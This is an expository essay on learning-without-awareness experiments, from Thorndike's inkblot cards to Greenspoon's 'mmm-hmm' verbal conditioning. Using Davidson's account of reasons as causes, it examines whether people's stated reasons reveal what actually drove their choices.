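# Do people's stated reasons reveal what drove their behaviour? The evidence from learning-without-awareness experiments

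## Why would learning without awareness cast doubt on people's reasons?

Learning without awareness occurs when rewards change a person's behaviour according to a rule the person cannot report. Psychologists have looked for it since the 1930s, mostly by rewarding people for one kind of response without telling them the rule, then asking what they had been doing and why. The results bear on the old question of whether the reasons people give for their actions are what moved them to act. The question now also arises about language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can explain their own answers.

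In an invented case, Anna sits at a table while an experimenter lays out painted cards, two at a time, and asks her to pick the card with the warmer colour. He has put a small pencil dot in the corner of one card in each pair and has never mentioned it. He says "right" when she picks the dotted card and "wrong" when she picks the other. He meant the dots to have nothing to do with colour. In the first fifty pairs, Anna picks the dotted card about half the time, as she would by chance. In the last fifty, she picks it forty times. When he asks how she made her choices, she says, apparently in good faith, that she looked at the colours and took the warmer one.

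Psychologists call the word "right" in this case reinforcement, a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. The contingency is the experimenter's rule linking a kind of response to reinforcement, here that a dotted card is followed by "right". The dot is a hidden cue, a feature that determines which response is reinforced and that Anna has had no reason to attend to. Awareness is the subject's ability to report the contingency when asked a suitable question.

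This sense of awareness is narrower than the everyday one. Anna heard every "right" and may well have seen the dots, but she counts as unaware if she cannot report that picking dots brought the "right". Whether she counts as aware also depends on which questions are considered suitable. *The Role of Awareness in Verbal Learning* (Bulgarella, 1965), a doctoral thesis, opens with a review of some thirty years of studies. It describes experimenters who judged awareness from the shape of the learning curve, from a brief general interview, from a long and specific one, or from notes that subjects wrote during the task. The same subject may count as unaware on one test and aware on another.

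### Reward without understanding

The expectation that Anna could learn about the dot without knowing it comes from the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who began by studying how animals escape from puzzle boxes. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) stated what he called the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely when it returns. Discomfort weakens the connection. Greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a greater change. Thorndike defined satisfaction by behaviour rather than feeling, as a state that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain and keep. He later gave up the half of the law about punishment, as Postman (1947) recounts in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, but kept the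 half about reward.

Thorndike deliberately stated the law of effect without reference to whether the learner understands what brought the reward. He argued that this law and a law of exercise (repetition strengthens a connection) together account for all learning. He denied that an inference, or the mere idea of an act, could by itself connect a response to a situation. He did think attention mattered. A cat that pushes a button with its nose while clawing at an opening learns less from its success than a cat that is attending to what its nose is doing. But a cat can attend to the act without any notion of the rule. Thorndike also held that one part of a situation may be especially influential in determining the response. If so, a dot in the corner of a card could determine a choice that the chooser believes is about colour.

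Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, points out that in Thorndike's theory the reward is not part of what the learner learns, which students of psychology often miss. The learner forms a bond between a situation and a response, and satisfaction fixes that bond. She comes, loosely speaking, to feel like making the response in that situation, without coming to expect anything. Hearst describes this process as automatic, mechanical and, in humans, often unconscious. If this is right, Anna's silence about the dot needs no special explanation. She has an inclination towards one of the cards, but she never learned a rule linking dots to "right", so she has no rule to report when the experimenter asks.

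Some critics' objections to the law bear directly on awareness. Postman warned that the law risked being circular, because Thorndike and his associates never seriously looked for evidence that "right" satisfied people other than the learning that the satisfaction was supposed to explain. The definition of reinforcement given above has a similar limit. Under that definition, a consequence counts as reinforcing once the behaviour has become more frequent, but the definition doesn't explain how the consequence made the behaviour more frequent.

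"Right" could have worked on Anna in more than one way. Postman cites the psychologist Edward Tolman and his co-workers, who argued that "right" and "wrong" may signal which response is correct. If "right" worked on Anna as information, we would expect her to have some idea of what the information was about and to be able to say it. Thorndike, by contrast, credited learning in his later writings to an "O.K. reaction" of the nerve cells, which he called "far from logical" and said strengthens wrong and useless connections too. Postman found this reaction so loosely defined that almost nothing could be predicted from it.

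Experiments with hidden cues, which Thorndike took up in the 1930s, offered a way to test whether reward strengthens behaviour automatically or works by giving people information. Outside the laboratory, smiles, laughter and pay follow some of the things people do and not others. If such consequences strengthen behaviour automatically, as Thorndike thought they did in every kind of learning, then people's conduct has many causes that they could not name. If reward works only on people who have some idea of what earns it, there is less reason to doubt their stated reasons. Later evidence went against Thorndike's view. In 1965 Bulgarella reported that most of the later experiments, which used more sensitive questioning, had found learning only in subjects who were aware.

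### Having a reason and acting because of it

Suppose for now that the dot did steer Anna's choices. That would not obviously make her answer wrong, because she certainly had the reason she gave. The experimenter had asked for the warmer card, and she wanted to do as he asked. The distinction needed here comes from Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted as the first essay in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001).

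In Donald Davidson's analysis, a reason has two parts: a "pro attitude" (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing whim) towards actions of a certain kind, and a belief that the action in question is of that kind. Anna, for example, wanted to pick warm cards and believed that this card was the warmer. The pair shows what the agent saw in favour of the act, and in that thin sense it justifies the act. Yet a person can have both parts, and perform the act, without doing it for that reason. In Davidson's example, a man exercises, wants to lose weight, and thinks that exercise will achieve this. All three can be true even if he exercised for some other reason. Saying that he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight adds a further claim. Davidson proposed that this claim is causal, and that the reason a person acted on is the one that caused the act.

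According to the book chapter *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers of the time held that reasons could not be causes, and that consensus broke up mainly because of Davidson. On the older view, giving a reason only places an act in an intelligible pattern. Anna's answer does that, so the experiment could not contradict it. On Davidson's view, she has made a claim about what produced her choices. The experimenter can have evidence against that claim, namely that her choices followed the dot and, if he checks, did not follow the colour.

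Davidson took reasons to be mental states, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes as a minority position today. On the opposing view, Othello was moved to kill Desdemona by her supposed infidelity, not by a fact about his own beliefs. The distinction between having a reason and acting on it holds on either view. The entry gives the example of someone who has two reasons to hoover early in the morning but acts on only one of them. The reasons are that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. The entry also separates the considerations that motivate a person from the facts that merely explain what the person did. The dot would be a fact of the second kind, because it would explain Anna's choices without ever having been a consideration in her mind.

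A sincere reason can therefore be false as a causal claim, because Anna can believe what she says and still be wrong about what produced her choice. In Davidson's example, someone who is poisoning Charles wants both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may be wrong about which motive made him do it, particularly since one is more pleasant to admit. Davidson still thought that people usually know their reasons without evidence or observation, so they don't normally need to produce evidence for them. But people who consult no evidence have no warning when they are mistaken.

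An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also titled *Reasons for Action*, gives a milder example, in which a vain person picks a certain shop because it has a mirror but isn't conscious of that motive. The vain shopper and the poisoner at least have the motives that move them. The shopper wants the mirror, whereas Anna has no wish about dots. If the dot moved her, she was moved by something that was not among her motives, so her mistake goes beyond confusing one motive with another.

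Her answer might also be incomplete rather than false. Perhaps, after many rewards, the dotted cards had come to *look* warmer to her. She would then have taken the card because it looked warmer, as she said, and the rewards would explain why it looked that way. Davidson allows for both simple explanations, which give an event's cause, and fuller ones, which say more about what led to it. Counting Anna's dotted choices would not show whether her reason was incomplete or false. The experimenter would have to show her single cards, with and without the dot, and see whether her ratings of their warmth had shifted too.

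### Four accounts of the mismatch

All this assumes that the dot drove Anna's choices and that she did not know it. Her forty dotted choices and her answer about colour do not establish either point, because they fit at least four different explanations.

She may have been unaware. Reward strengthened her tendency to pick dotted cards, and when the question came she produced a post-hoc rationalisation: a sincere reason, made up after the act, that does not name what caused it. (Davidson used "rationalization" for any explanation that gives the agent's reason, true ones included; the psychologists' sense is the narrower one.)

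Alternatively, she may have followed a correlated hypothesis, a rule of her own that differs from the experimenter's but often leads to the rewarded response. For example, if the experimenter had unintentionally put more of the dots on the warmer cards, she could often have earned the reward by choosing warmer cards. Bulgarella credits the idea to Dulany, who noticed that people rewarded for saying plural nouns might simply be naming things in series, such as diamonds, rubies and pearls.

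A third possibility is that Anna noticed early on that choosing dots earned a "right", used this, and had forgotten it by the time he asked. A person who had been using the dots might also fail to mention them because the question was poor. "How did you choose?", for example, might prompt only a remark about colour.

Finally, she may have known the rule when he asked but concealed it, perhaps because choosing by a pencil mark in a task about colour felt like cheating.

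Anna's choices show that she had no access to a cause of her behaviour only if she was unaware of it. If she was following a correlated hypothesis, her stated reason is true and the experimenter has misdescribed what she was doing. If she forgot, the problem is her memory and the timing of the interview. She knew the cause while she was choosing, and an earlier or more exact question might have caught it, although asking outright about dots may give the rule away. If she concealed her reason, she still knows what it was, and the experimenter needs to make it easier for her to be candid. None of these remedies would help if Anna was unaware. Even if she were honest, had a perfect memory and faced a very patient interviewer, she would still talk about colour. The experimenter could find the dot's influence only by moving it and watching how her choices changed.

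People can also be unaware of what drove a choice without giving a false reason for it. If Anna was unaware, she could have truthfully said that she did not know how she chose. Learning without awareness mainly shows that people can fail to know a cause of their behaviour. It casts doubt on their stated reasons because some people give a reason anyway and believe it.

Different accounts can also be true of different people in the same experiment, and an average will hide this. Suppose that twenty-five of a hundred subjects work out the dot rule, use it every time, and deny it afterwards, while the other seventy-five choose at chance. The group then picks the dotted card on 62.5 per cent of trials, which looks like modest learning by everyone. An experimenter who trusted both the average and the denials would report learning without awareness, even though the only subjects who learned the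 rule were aware of it.

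## What did Thorndike's hidden-cue experiments show?

Anna's case is a variation on an experiment by Edward Thorndike, which Hearst describes. Thorndike ran it after he went back to studying learning around 1930. The experimenter showed the subject two cards with lines on them and asked for the card with the longer lines, though the lines were equally long on both. He said "right" if the chosen card had some apparently irrelevant feature, such as a small inkblot, and "wrong" if it did not. Some subjects realized that the blot mattered, and Thorndike removed them from the results. The rest insisted that they were choosing only by length, but their scores still improved greatly because they picked the card with the blot more and more often.

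Hearst's account is good evidence of how the experiment worked. But he was writing more than sixty years later and doesn't give the scores, the number of subjects or how many of them Thorndike removed, so his account is poor evidence of how large the effect was.

### Why the lines had to be equal

Suppose, using invented numbers, that after training a subject picks the marked card in 70 of 100 choices. If nothing connected her choices with the blot, we would expect about 50. Someone choosing at random would reach 70 or more only about once in 25,000 such sets, so luck is a poor explanation. This leaves open whether her judgements of length could have produced the extra 20.

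If the lines had differed in length, subjects could have raised their scores by judging length alone. Suppose the longer line had happened to be on the marked card in 70 of the 100 pairs. A subject who judged every pair correctly would have picked 70 marked cards, even if the blot had no effect on her. Her score would have risen because she was getting better at judging length, and what she said about her choices would have been correct.

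Equal lines remove this possibility, because there is no difference in length to get better at detecting. The subject may still prefer, say, the card on the left. But if the experimenter puts the blot on the left and the right equally often and in no regular order, that preference will lead her to a marked card half the time. The same is true of any other habit unconnected with the blot, including guessing from the last few "rights" where the next one will fall. To pick the marked card reliably more than half the time, she must be responding to the blot or to something that occurs with it.

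The experimenter himself could give away which card was marked. If he tended to lay that card down second, or to glance at it, a subject could score 70 by following his hands or his eyes. She would then have a correlated hypothesis or be responding to another hidden cue. Making the lines equal rules out length as the explanation, but the experimenter also has to randomise the position of the blot and avoid giving it away.

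The extra 20 understates how often the blot mattered. Suppose the blot settled *n* of the 100 choices and the subject chose at random in the rest. She would then pick *n* + (100 − *n*)/2 marked cards, which equals 70 when *n* is 40. In 20 of those 40 choices, she would have picked the marked card even without the blot.

These calculations all assume a chance score of 50, which may be wrong. Postman criticised Thorndike for a similar assumption in his studies of punishment, which compared people's responses with random guessing. People's natural preferences are usually not random, and Postman thought the experimenter should measure them. An inkblot, for example, may attract the eye. If subjects who hear neither "right" nor "wrong" pick the marked card 60 times in 100, the training accounts for only 10 of our 70. This objection is weaker against Thorndike's result than it would be against a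 single score, because Hearst reports that subjects improved, and a fixed preference for blots would not grow. The preference could have grown with practice alone, but another of Thorndike's experiments is some evidence against that. He had blindfolded people draw hundreds of four-inch lines without telling them how they were doing, and the lengths they drew most often at the start did not become more frequent. They improved only when he told them how long their lines were.

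### Could the blot have made a line look longer?

The equal lines show that real length did not guide the choices. Apparent length may have done so all the same.

As with Anna's colours, the rewards may have changed how the cards looked, making lines on blotted cards seem slightly longer. If so, "I chose the longer line" is false about the lines' actual lengths, but "I chose the line that looked longer" is true and correctly describes the last step before the choice.

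Such a subject would score 70, and so would one whom the blot drew directly to the card. The single-card test would distinguish the two here too, if subjects estimated length in inches before and after the training. Hearst's description doesn't show which explanation is correct.

I would not dismiss the idea that the lines looked different, because the experimenter was in effect teaching it.

 

Each time the experimenter said "right", the subject was being told that the lines on the marked card were the longer ones. In the invented case she heard this 70 times in 100 from the person who had set the task and presumably knew the answers, so it was reasonable for her to believe that she was judging length, and doing it well. This limits how far the result applies to ordinary life, where people don't usually have an experimenter falsely telling them that they are succeeding at what they think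 they are doing.

Even on this more charitable reading, her account would be a poor guide to her behaviour. Someone could predict her next choice better by looking for the blot than by measuring the lines, and she could not have told them this.

### Gold cards and unfinished words

Thorndike's son Robert helped with several of these experiments. Hearst writes that for one of them, Robert bought hundreds of different Christmas cards, many with gold on them somewhere. The experimenter showed each subject the cards in pairs, asked which one they liked better, and said "Yes, I like that one, too" whenever they chose a card with gold on it. Many subjects came to choose the gold card consistently.

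This is closer to everyday life than the inkblot, since people often agree with one another's tastes and seldom say "right" to them. But it is weaker evidence that stated reasons are false, because the experimenter asked the subjects what they liked, and they may have come to like gold. According to Blumer's *Review of The Psychology of Wants, Interests and Attitudes*, Thorndike's thesis in his 1935 book was that repetition and reward produce people's wants and other emotional activities. If the reward produced a liking here, "I liked this one best" was a true statement of the reason. In Donald Davidson's terms, the experimenter would have changed the subject's pro attitude. The subject would not know where her taste came from, but that is a smaller failure than being wrong about what she based her choice on.

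The Christmas cards also lack the control that the equal lines provided. Real cards differ in many ways, so if the gold ones tended to be more ornate, a subject could have learned to prefer ornate cards rather than gold ones. She might also have noticed the experimenter's taste and politely gone along with it. Hearst calls it "a tricky business" to determine whether subjects noticed the favourable comments and what prompted them, and says researchers now seriously question whether learning without awareness occurs in many situations like these.

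Thorndike used a less natural task in another study. *Laboratory Studies of Behavior Without Awareness*, a review of the field by Adams (1957), describes it, citing Thorndike's *The fundamentals of learning* (1932). Subjects filled in the missing letters of words that could be completed in more than one way. For example, to use an invented item, "sa_e" could become "safe", "sale", "same" or "save". The experimenter said "right" when the subject put a *v* after an *a*, or followed a similar rule for what came after a *b*, and called everything else wrong. Thorndike reported that three of the eight subjects learned to respond to the rules without being aware of them.

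Three out of eight subjects is a small number on which to base a general law. The other five must either have failed to learn or have learned and known the rule. If most of them failed, reward was not strengthening responses very automatically, and if most knew the rule, learning usually came with awareness even in Thorndike's laboratory. The evidence from the other three also depends on how well he questioned them. A subject who had noticed that *v* was often a good letter, but had not worked out when, might have had no rule to state and still have done better than before.

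Thorndike was confident of his interpretation partly because he had other evidence that reward acts mechanically. He said the process was "as natural in its action" as a stone falling. He considered the spread of effect, as he called it, the most significant finding of his career. Subjects heard a long list of words and guessed a number from 1 to 10 for each. The experimenter arbitrarily called one guess right and those around it wrong. When subjects went through the list again, they were more likely to repeat a wrong guess the nearer it had been to the right one. Thorndike argued that nobody has a logical reason to repeat one wrong answer rather than another, so the reward must also have strengthened the wrong guesses near the right one. According to Hearst, later results support the effect for words just after the rewarded one but not for those before it. Researchers usually explain the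 effect by supposing that people confuse nearby positions in the list, which does not require reward to strengthen wrong answers directly.

### What gradual learning seemed to prove

In 1934 Thorndike and his co-worker Rock tried to detect awareness from the course of learning. Bulgarella says learning without awareness mattered to Thorndike especially because it could explain how people acquire emotions, attitudes and social conduct. The experiments concerned much simpler things.

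In one of Thorndike's experiments, the experimenter read out words one at a time, and the subject replied with the first word that came to mind. *The Influence of a Period of 'Incidental' Learning Upon Subsequent Learning*, a master's thesis by Porter (1936), gives an example. If the word was "yours", the experimenter rewarded the reply "truly" because it completes a familiar phrase, but called "mine" wrong because it is related to "yours" by meaning. The hidden rule was therefore to continue the phrase rather than respond to the word's meaning. Over the session, subjects gave more and more replies that continued a phrase.

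In the other experiment, the subject sat at a large block whose top was hidden by a screen and whose underside was visible in a mirror. She put a finger of one hand on a tack in the centre of the underside and, with the other hand, tried to touch a stylus to the corresponding point on top. The experimenter said "right" only when she touched the surface within one particular quadrant around the centre, neither too near the centre nor too far from it. If she did as he had asked and touched the point directly above the tack, he would say "wrong". Doing the stated task well therefore worked against her, whereas in the equal-lines experiment it merely didn't help her earn a "right". Subjects nevertheless drifted towards the rewarded area.

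Thorndike and Rock took this gradual improvement as a sign that their subjects were unaware. They reasoned that in the word task, a person who suddenly realises she should continue the phrase can apply the rule to the next word, so her score should jump from a moderate percentage to a high one. If reward is instead strengthening a tendency a little at a time, her score should rise gradually.

The argument depends on two assumptions: that people who know the rule improve suddenly, and that only people who don't know it improve gradually. Irwin, Kauffman, Prior and Weaver tested these assumptions in the same year by repeating the word experiment with an extra group, whom they told why the experimenter was saying "right" and "wrong". This group knew the rule from the beginning but also improved gradually. Porter adds that they did not improve at a significantly different rate from subjects who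 were apparently unaware. Irwin and his colleagues concluded that experimenters who claim their subjects are unaware must prove it.

This simple experiment was damaging because, if informed people produce the same curve, we cannot use the curve to tell who was informed. The curves probably match because knowing the rule in this task does not make it easy to follow. Thorndike and Rock had confused learning the rule with learning to follow it. A subject may know that she should continue a phrase but still think first of "mine" when she hears "yours", so she needs practice at finding the other kind of reply.

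A smooth curve can come from averaging people who each learned suddenly, as well as from slow strengthening. Ten subjects might each continue the phrase 40 per cent of the time until they discover the rule, and 90 per cent of the time afterwards. If one more of them discovered it in each block of words, the group's average would rise by five points a block, from 40 to 90 per cent.

Irwin and his colleagues removed the evidence that Thorndike and Rock's subjects were unaware, but did not show that the subjects were aware, so the experiment is compatible with either view.

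### Asking subjects for the rule

To remedy this, Postman and Jarrett ran the word task again in 1952 with two groups. They told one group the principle at the start. They didn't tell the other group, but after every twenty words they asked its members to state the principle if they could.

Bulgarella reports that both groups improved and that most of the uninformed subjects eventually stated the principle correctly. Those who never stated it did not show a significant amount of learning. Adams describes the same result as a slight trend towards learning even among subjects who could not state the principle. The two descriptions are compatible, since a slight trend can fall short of statistical significance, and such a trend may reflect a real but weak effect or only chance. Either way, it is much smaller than the great improvement Hearst reports for the marked cards, and it gives little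 support to the view that reward works just as well on people who cannot say what earns it.

Another of Postman and Jarrett's findings is more favourable to Thorndike. The subjects who eventually stated the principle had begun to improve, gradually but significantly, before they stated it. Perhaps reward had already changed their replies, and they found the rule by noticing what they had started to say. But they may instead have had a half-formed idea that helped them before they were ready to state it as the principle. The timing of the questions makes this hard to judge. A subject who worked out the rule at the fifth word of a block could not report it until the twentieth, so she could have used it for fifteen replies before anyone asked her about it.

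Philbrick and Postman tried a simpler rule in 1955, expecting it to make learning without awareness more likely. Subjects answered each word with a number, and the correct number was one less than the number of letters in the word, so the answer to "table" was four. This time the subjects who could not state the rule did learn a significant amount, though they consistently did worse than those who eventually stated it. In 1959 DiVesta and Blake used the same procedure and found that people learned both when the experimenters encouraged them to look for a principle and when the experimenters discouraged them from looking. Encouragement improved both learning and awareness.

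These results are the best support for Thorndike in this group of studies, but they have a fairly ordinary explanation. A subject who gave larger numbers to longer words would be right more often than one who guessed. She would count as unaware because she could not have stated the exact rule, even though she was deliberately following a nearly correct idea. To rule this out, the experimenters would have had to ask subjects about partial ideas as well as the full principle.

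The critics tested the word task, however, so their results do not apply directly to the marked cards. Thorndike identified the unaware subjects in the inkblot experiment by what they said, so that experiment is unaffected by the learning curve's failure as a test. By questioning people repeatedly, Postman and Jarrett also revealed that there was a principle to find. Adams therefore separates experiments in which the subject believes there is a cue, without knowing what kind, from those in which the subject doesn't suspect one. Someone comparing two lines has no reason to look for a hidden rule and may be less likely to discover it.

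That difference means Thorndike's result could be right, but doesn't confirm it. Adams thought that laboratory work had established only one form of behaviour without awareness beyond question, and that form differs from the one Thorndike reported. His earliest example is an experiment by Peirce and Jastrow, published in 1884, in which people judged small changes in a weight resting on a fingertip. They were right more often than chance even when they had no confidence in their answers. They knew that they were supposed to be judging weight but didn't know that they were succeeding, whereas Thorndike's subjects, if Hearst's account is right, were wrong about which feature they were responding to. Adams believed that other kinds of behaviour without awareness occur frequently, but he found that the experiments on them had alternative explanations, failed or missing replications, or effects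 too small to be statistically significant.

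## What did Greenspoon's verbal-conditioning experiment show?

Thorndike's experimenters said "right" and "wrong", which told their subjects that the task had correct answers. The American psychologist Joel Greenspoon used a task without correct answers. He asked people to say any words they liked, and made a small noise after some of the words. His experiment prompted many others on verbal conditioning, which means changing how often a person says a certain kind of word by reinforcing it.

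Greenspoon's question came from psychotherapy. According to Behavior Analysis History's *Greenspoon, Joel*, he was a graduate student at Indiana University when the behaviourist B. F. Skinner chaired the psychology department, and Skinner's animal experiments inspired him to apply the same principles to people. Carl Rogers's "non-directive" therapy was popular at the time, and Greenspoon argued that its therapists were reinforcing behaviour whenever they murmured "um-hmm" or "uh-huh". If he was right, a therapist who only meant to show she was listening could be changing what her patient talked about, and the patient would probably think he had chosen the subject himself.

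Greenspoon (1955), in *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds on the frequency of two responses*, tested the sounds "mmm-hmm" and "huh-uh" on two classes of response, plural nouns and all other words. Subjects said single words for 50 minutes, and Greenspoon made the sounds only in the first 25. In the best-known condition, he said "mmm-hmm" immediately after each plural noun. This more than doubled the percentage of plurals among fourteen subjects, compared with a control group that didn't hear the sound.

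Thompson (1973) reports in *Shaping Appropriate Verbal Responses in a Social Situation with a Withdrawn Retarded Adolescent* that reinforcement had less effect on words other than plural nouns. Greenspoon suggested that subjects already said so many of these words that there was little room for an increase. If nine words in ten are not plural nouns, for example, their share can grow by only a ninth, while the share of plurals could in principle grow tenfold. The weaker effect is therefore poor evidence that these words are harder to reinforce.

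Greenspoon interviewed his subjects afterwards. Fewer than 15 per cent could state the connection between the sound and the kind of word, and he left those subjects out of the analysis.

Greenspoon's result combines two claims, that "mmm-hmm" changed what people said and that it did so without their awareness. The first could be true even if the second is false. A subject who noticed that the experimenter said "mmm-hmm" after plurals, and used more of them to be helpful, would have changed her speech and could explain why.

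### Did the sounds change what people said?

Other experimenters obtained similar changes with different reinforcers. Sidowski (1954) seated thirteen people in front of a light bulb and asked them to say any words they could think of. He told them their job was to make the light blink as often as possible, and it blinked after plural words. All of them began to say more plurals, and the average share of plurals rose from 23 to 35 per cent.

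Cohen and colleagues (1954) tested forty male patients with 80 cards, each showing a verb and six pronouns. For each card, the patient made up a sentence using the verb and one of the pronouns, and the experimenter said "good" if it began with "I" or "we". Such sentences increased from 44 per cent of the first twenty to 64 per cent of the last twenty. In the control group they fell from 43 to 41 per cent, so practice or boredom is unlikely to explain the increase.

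The most detailed results are in Wilson and Verplanck's *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants* (1956). Fifteen psychology students acted as experimenters and tested fellow students, usually in the subject's own room. Each subject had to say 800 words. The experimenter did not respond to the first 100, reinforced either plural nouns or adverbs during the next 300, stopped reinforcing for 100, and reinforced the other class during the last 300. To reinforce a word, half the experimenters said a casual "mmm-hmmm" or "good", while the others conspicuously wrote the word down.

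Plurals became more frequent in 13 of 14 subjects, with a median increase of 95 per cent. Writing the word down worked about as well as speaking. When reinforcement stopped, plurals became less frequent in 8 of the 11 subjects with figures, a result chance would produce about one time in ten. Wilson and Verplanck thought that 100 words were probably too few to show the full effect of stopping. Adverbs also increased in 6 of the 7 subjects who used any at the start, but nine others had used none, so the experimenter had nothing to reinforce.

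Their second experiment is more convincing because it compared two kinds of word within the same session. Half the experimenters reinforced words related to travel, and the other half reinforced words related to living things. The reinforced kind became more frequent in 14 of 16 subjects, while the other kind did not change significantly. Warming up or running out of common words would not explain why subjects shifted towards whichever topic their experimenter reinforced. When reinforcement stopped, the reinforced words became less frequent in 13 of the 16.

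Wilson and Verplanck concluded that the Greenspoon effect "is easily reproduced". But in *The Operant Conditioning of Human Motor Behavior* (1956), William Verplanck describes a class of students who struggled to reproduce it. The students used a smile, "Mmmm" or "Good" as reinforcement. A few did well with some subjects, but most failed with every subject. Verplanck had the impression that the successful students were the best-looking and most mature, and tended to have prestige. He inferred that the method worked when the subject cared what the experimenter did, and so noticed it and responded.

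He therefore changed the procedure so that subjects had to respond to the reinforcement. In one version, they recorded a point each time the experimenter tapped the table with a pencil. Failures then became much less common.

Other studies also had mixed results. Thompson cites a 1958 review by Krasner in which about a quarter of verbal-conditioning studies had found no increase. Mandler and Kaplan found that "mmm-hmm" reinforced some people's responses and punished others'. In a study by Kanfer, one of the largest differences was between experimenters rather than experimental conditions, although he had taken precautions to limit the experimenters' contact with subjects.

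There is good evidence that a listener's small responses can change what a speaker says, but much weaker evidence that they do so automatically. Thorndike compared the action of reward to the fall of a stone, but an effect that automatic should not depend on the experimenter's prestige. If "mmm-hmm" works mainly when people care what the experimenter thinks, they may be taking it as a sign of what the experimenter wants.

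### Conversations with friends and roommates

Saying single words to someone with a data sheet is odd enough to make people wonder about the purpose. To avoid this, Verplanck had students try conditioning in ordinary conversation, without telling the other person about the experiment (*The Control Of The Content Of Conversation*, 1955). Seventeen students from Harvard and Radcliffe talked to 24 people, mostly friends and roommates, on subjects ranging from Marxism to the pianist Liberace.

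With seventeen of these speakers, the student secretly counted opinions (statements that began with words such as "I think" or "I believe") for the first ten minutes. For the next ten minutes, the student agreed with every opinion or paraphrased it. In the last ten, the student either disagreed with every opinion or stopped responding. The median share of opinions among all statements rose from 32 to 56 per cent, then fell to 33. With the other seven speakers, the student agreed, went silent and agreed again, and the share fell from 57 to 30 per cent, then rose to 60.

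For all 24 speakers, opinions made up a larger share of what they said once the student began to reinforce them. If each speaker had been equally likely to go up or down, this would happen about once in 17 million experiments. Chance is not the explanation, but the calculation assumes that the students counted accurately.

There are reasons to doubt that they were. The student who expected the effect also judged what counted as an opinion, responded to it and kept the tally, often as doodles or marks in the margin of a book. Only one student used a tape recorder. Verplanck considered whether the students had made up their data and rejected the possibility "without hesitation", citing their previous work and the consistency of the results. But consistency is weak evidence of honesty, because students who knew what results to expect could have invented consistent ones. The perfect record is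 also surprising compared with the class in which most students failed with all their subjects, although the students in the conversation study had more training in conditioning.

Students could have miscounted without cheating. "It seems to me" is easy to miss in a quick exchange, and a student waiting to agree with opinions may hear more of them. Verplanck doubted that expectations had affected the counts much, partly because some students had been sceptical about the experiment. He thought repeating it and recording both speakers on tape would settle the matter.

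Azrin, Holz and colleagues re-examined Verplanck's study in *The control of the content of conversation through reinforcement* (1973, first published in 1961). According to Thompson, Holz and Azrin later argued that recording and reinforcing speech while controlling one's own behaviour seemed too demanding for one observer. Ulrich, who worked on the re-examination, found in a study of his own that most subjects walked out when the experimenter only agreed with their opinions. Verplanck, by contrast, mentions speakers leaving or falling silent only after the agreement had stopped.

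The conversation study is even weaker evidence about awareness. Verplanck says that no speaker gave any sign of knowing about the experiment, but he does not report that the students questioned the speakers. Some speakers became angry in the last ten minutes and complained that the student was disagreeable or uninterested, so they had noticed a change in the student's responses. A person can know that her roommate likes hearing her opinions without suspecting that the roommate is counting them. The students also ended the experiment if the other person became suspicious, which removed some of the people most likely to be aware.

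Verplanck also reports that he once described the experiment to someone in casual conversation, and that person then tried it on him. Although he knew that agreement could draw out opinions, he showed the effect without noticing that it was happening to him.

The doubts about student experimenters partly apply to Wilson and Verplanck's experiments, where students also knew which words they hoped to hear. Plural nouns left less room for error because they are easier to identify than opinions and subjects said them one at a time. "Words that have to do with travel" is a looser category, so students might have counted borderline words.

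### What could a short interview miss?

Greenspoon's evidence that his subjects were unaware came from the interview. In *The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning*, Dixon (1966) describes this interview as short. It also began only after a subject had spent 25 minutes saying words without hearing either sound. A subject who noticed in the tenth minute that plurals brought an "mmm-hmm", and used this for a while, might have forgotten it by the interview or thought it no longer relevant.

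A subject could also have been following a correlated hypothesis, meaning a different rule that tended to produce plurals. In Dulany's example, the subject was trying to name jewels, and so would have had nothing to report about plurals. Dulany later repeated the experiment to test an explanation of this kind.

The experimenter's own description of the reinforced class may also be wrong. Salzinger and colleagues (1963) repeated Greenspoon's experiment, extended it to continuous speech, and found that they had strengthened only plurals ending in the sound of *s* or *z*, rather than plurals in general. A subject who said that she got an "mmm-hmm" for words ending in *s* would have been nearly right, but an interviewer listening for "plural nouns" could still have classed her as unaware.

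Even a few mistakes of this kind could matter, because a few aware subjects could account for a rise in the group's average, as they could with the dotted cards. Suppose, with invented figures, that plurals make up 10 per cent of what fourteen people say at first. If two of them work out the rule, say only plurals from then on and don't admit it when interviewed, the average rises to about 23 per cent even if the other twelve don't change. Greenspoon discarded aware subjects, but that prevents the problem only if the interview identifies them.

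Wilson and Verplanck's questioning suggests that awareness may have been more common than Greenspoon thought. They asked subjects only to tell all they could about the experiment, and the subjects still reported a good deal.

| What subjects reported | Plural nouns and adverbs | Travel or living things |
|---|---:|---:|
| The reinforcement and the correct class of word | 6 | 3 |
| The reinforcement and a related class | 2 | 5 |
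| The reinforcement but no class | 4 | 5 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 15 |

In the first experiment, six of fourteen subjects (43 per cent) correctly named a reinforced class, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in Greenspoon's. The interview may not explain all of this difference, since people talking to a fellow student in their own rooms may have been franker. The spoken cues, as well as the conspicuous writing, gave the experiment away. Six of the seven subjects who heard "mmm-hmmm" or "good" mentioned it, the same proportion as mentioned the writing.

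In the second experiment, only three of fifteen subjects (20 per cent) named the class correctly. Counting those who named a related class, such as "geographic locations" for travel words, raises this to eight of fifteen (53 per cent). The stricter count is misleading about why these people spoke as they did. One of Wilson and Verplanck's examples is a subject who might say "I knew you liked cities, states, and countries, and so I said them." This subject gives a good account of why place names became more frequent, even without having discovered the experimenter's exact rule. Wilson and Verplanck remarked that subjects seemed to be following instructions they had given themselves.

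Nevertheless, some subjects whose speech changed could report neither the reinforcement nor the kind of word they were saying more often. Wilson and Verplanck saw "no striking difference" between the behaviour of subjects who became aware and those who did not. They give no separate figures, and with such small groups only a large difference would be striking. But their totals offer some support for the view that unaware subjects changed too. If the fourteen people they questioned were the same fourteen whose plurals they counted, all but one said more plurals, including at least five of the six who named no class at all.

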